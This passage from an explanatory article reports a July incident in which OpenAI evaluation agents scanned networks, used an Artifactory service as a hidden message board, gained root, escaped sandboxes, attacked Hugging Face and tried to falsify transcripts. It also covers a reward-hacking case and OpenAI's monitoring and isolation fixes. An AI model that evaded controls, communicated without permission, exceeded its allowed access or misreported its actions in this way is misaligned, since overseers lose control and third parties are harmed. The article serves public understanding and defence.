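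An earlier warning came on 27 June, when the monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's network for open ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Suspicious activity is easier to accept in a test where agents are told to attack software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that an internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access a month earlier.

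On 5 July, after Artifactory failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed two days later. On 9 July, two agents separately gained root in the VM containing their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory instead.

### OpenAI's changes

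On 20 July OpenAI shut down six pods that its models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to send messages. It reinstalled the nodes it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. This was sensible because an attacker with root can leave changes that a search doesn't find.

OpenAI also moved all workloads in this research environment into microVMs. It initially blocked all their outgoing connections and later removed Artifactory from the environment. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model that had driven the Hugging Face attack.

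OpenAI is also making longer-term changes:

- **Isolation.** Risky or untrusted code from models must run in a VM. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- **Networks.** One set of controls covers each sandbox and an independent set covers the cluster. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network limits.
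- **Detection.** OpenAI is installing more sensors on hosts to look for privilege escalation, along with decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.
- **Response.** If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The exploit used on 19 July would no longer be enough by itself to escape if the job ran in a microVM. OpenAI's agents have since escaped VMs in the company's own tests, so it still needs the network limits and monitoring. Its report includes no measurements of how well the new controls work together.

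OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That test was retrospective, and OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. It doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a new kind of attack or how many false alarms they would cause.

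Agents in the July evaluations often wrote openly about their plans, even while trying to falsify their transcripts. Monitoring their reasoning might therefore have worked well in this case. But it can't detect a malicious package that attacks the kernel without the agent's knowledge, because the package leaves no reasoning to read.

### Security or alignment

OpenAI describes the incident as a failure of both alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and safeguards. It identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating to get a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. It also admits that it left important safeguards out of the evaluations and should have responded earlier.

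OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website offered no way to do so. The agent found that its browser ran with root privileges, used them to give itself root access and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which could make it more likely to do something similar.

METR calls the Hugging Face attack a misalignment incident and found that agents joined it even though they recognised it was outside their task. Its investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. METR therefore drew no conclusion about the escalation of 19 July or about whether security or alignment was the main failure.

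Several outside critics put more weight on security. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" and says talk of autonomous models lets it avoid responsibility. The computer scientist Cal Newport says the real issue is "OpenAI's sloppiness", since ExploitGym agents are designed to break into systems. Lawfare criticizes OpenAI's first disclosure for not describing the failure as negligence or a misconfigured sandbox.

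Others think the model's behaviour matters too. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says the agent cheated at the task it was given rather than going rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He also says a company building such systems has to be able to contain them.

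The electrical engineer Daniel Alabi faults OpenAI for judging the risk only once, at the start of the test. He thinks developers should reassess a long task whenever an agent gains a new capability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Under that approach, root access in a sandbox's VM on 9 July would have been a reason to stop the evaluation.

Most of these comments concern Hugging Face. The case for calling the 19 July incident a security failure is stronger, because agents used a published exploit against an ordinary container and responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. A criminal or a malicious package could have used the same weaknesses. Poor alignment helps explain why the agents attacked OpenAI's systems without being told to, but better alignment would not have repaired the kernel or protected the secrets from another attacker.

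Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't check how clearly OpenAI told the agents which systems were off limits, which makes the agents' behaviour harder to judge.

The incident is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try to become root. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent, and some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure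 more than a hundredfold.

That reduction applies to agents acting on their own initiative under those safeguards. It doesn't protect a host from someone who uses a capable model to attack it, and OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon.
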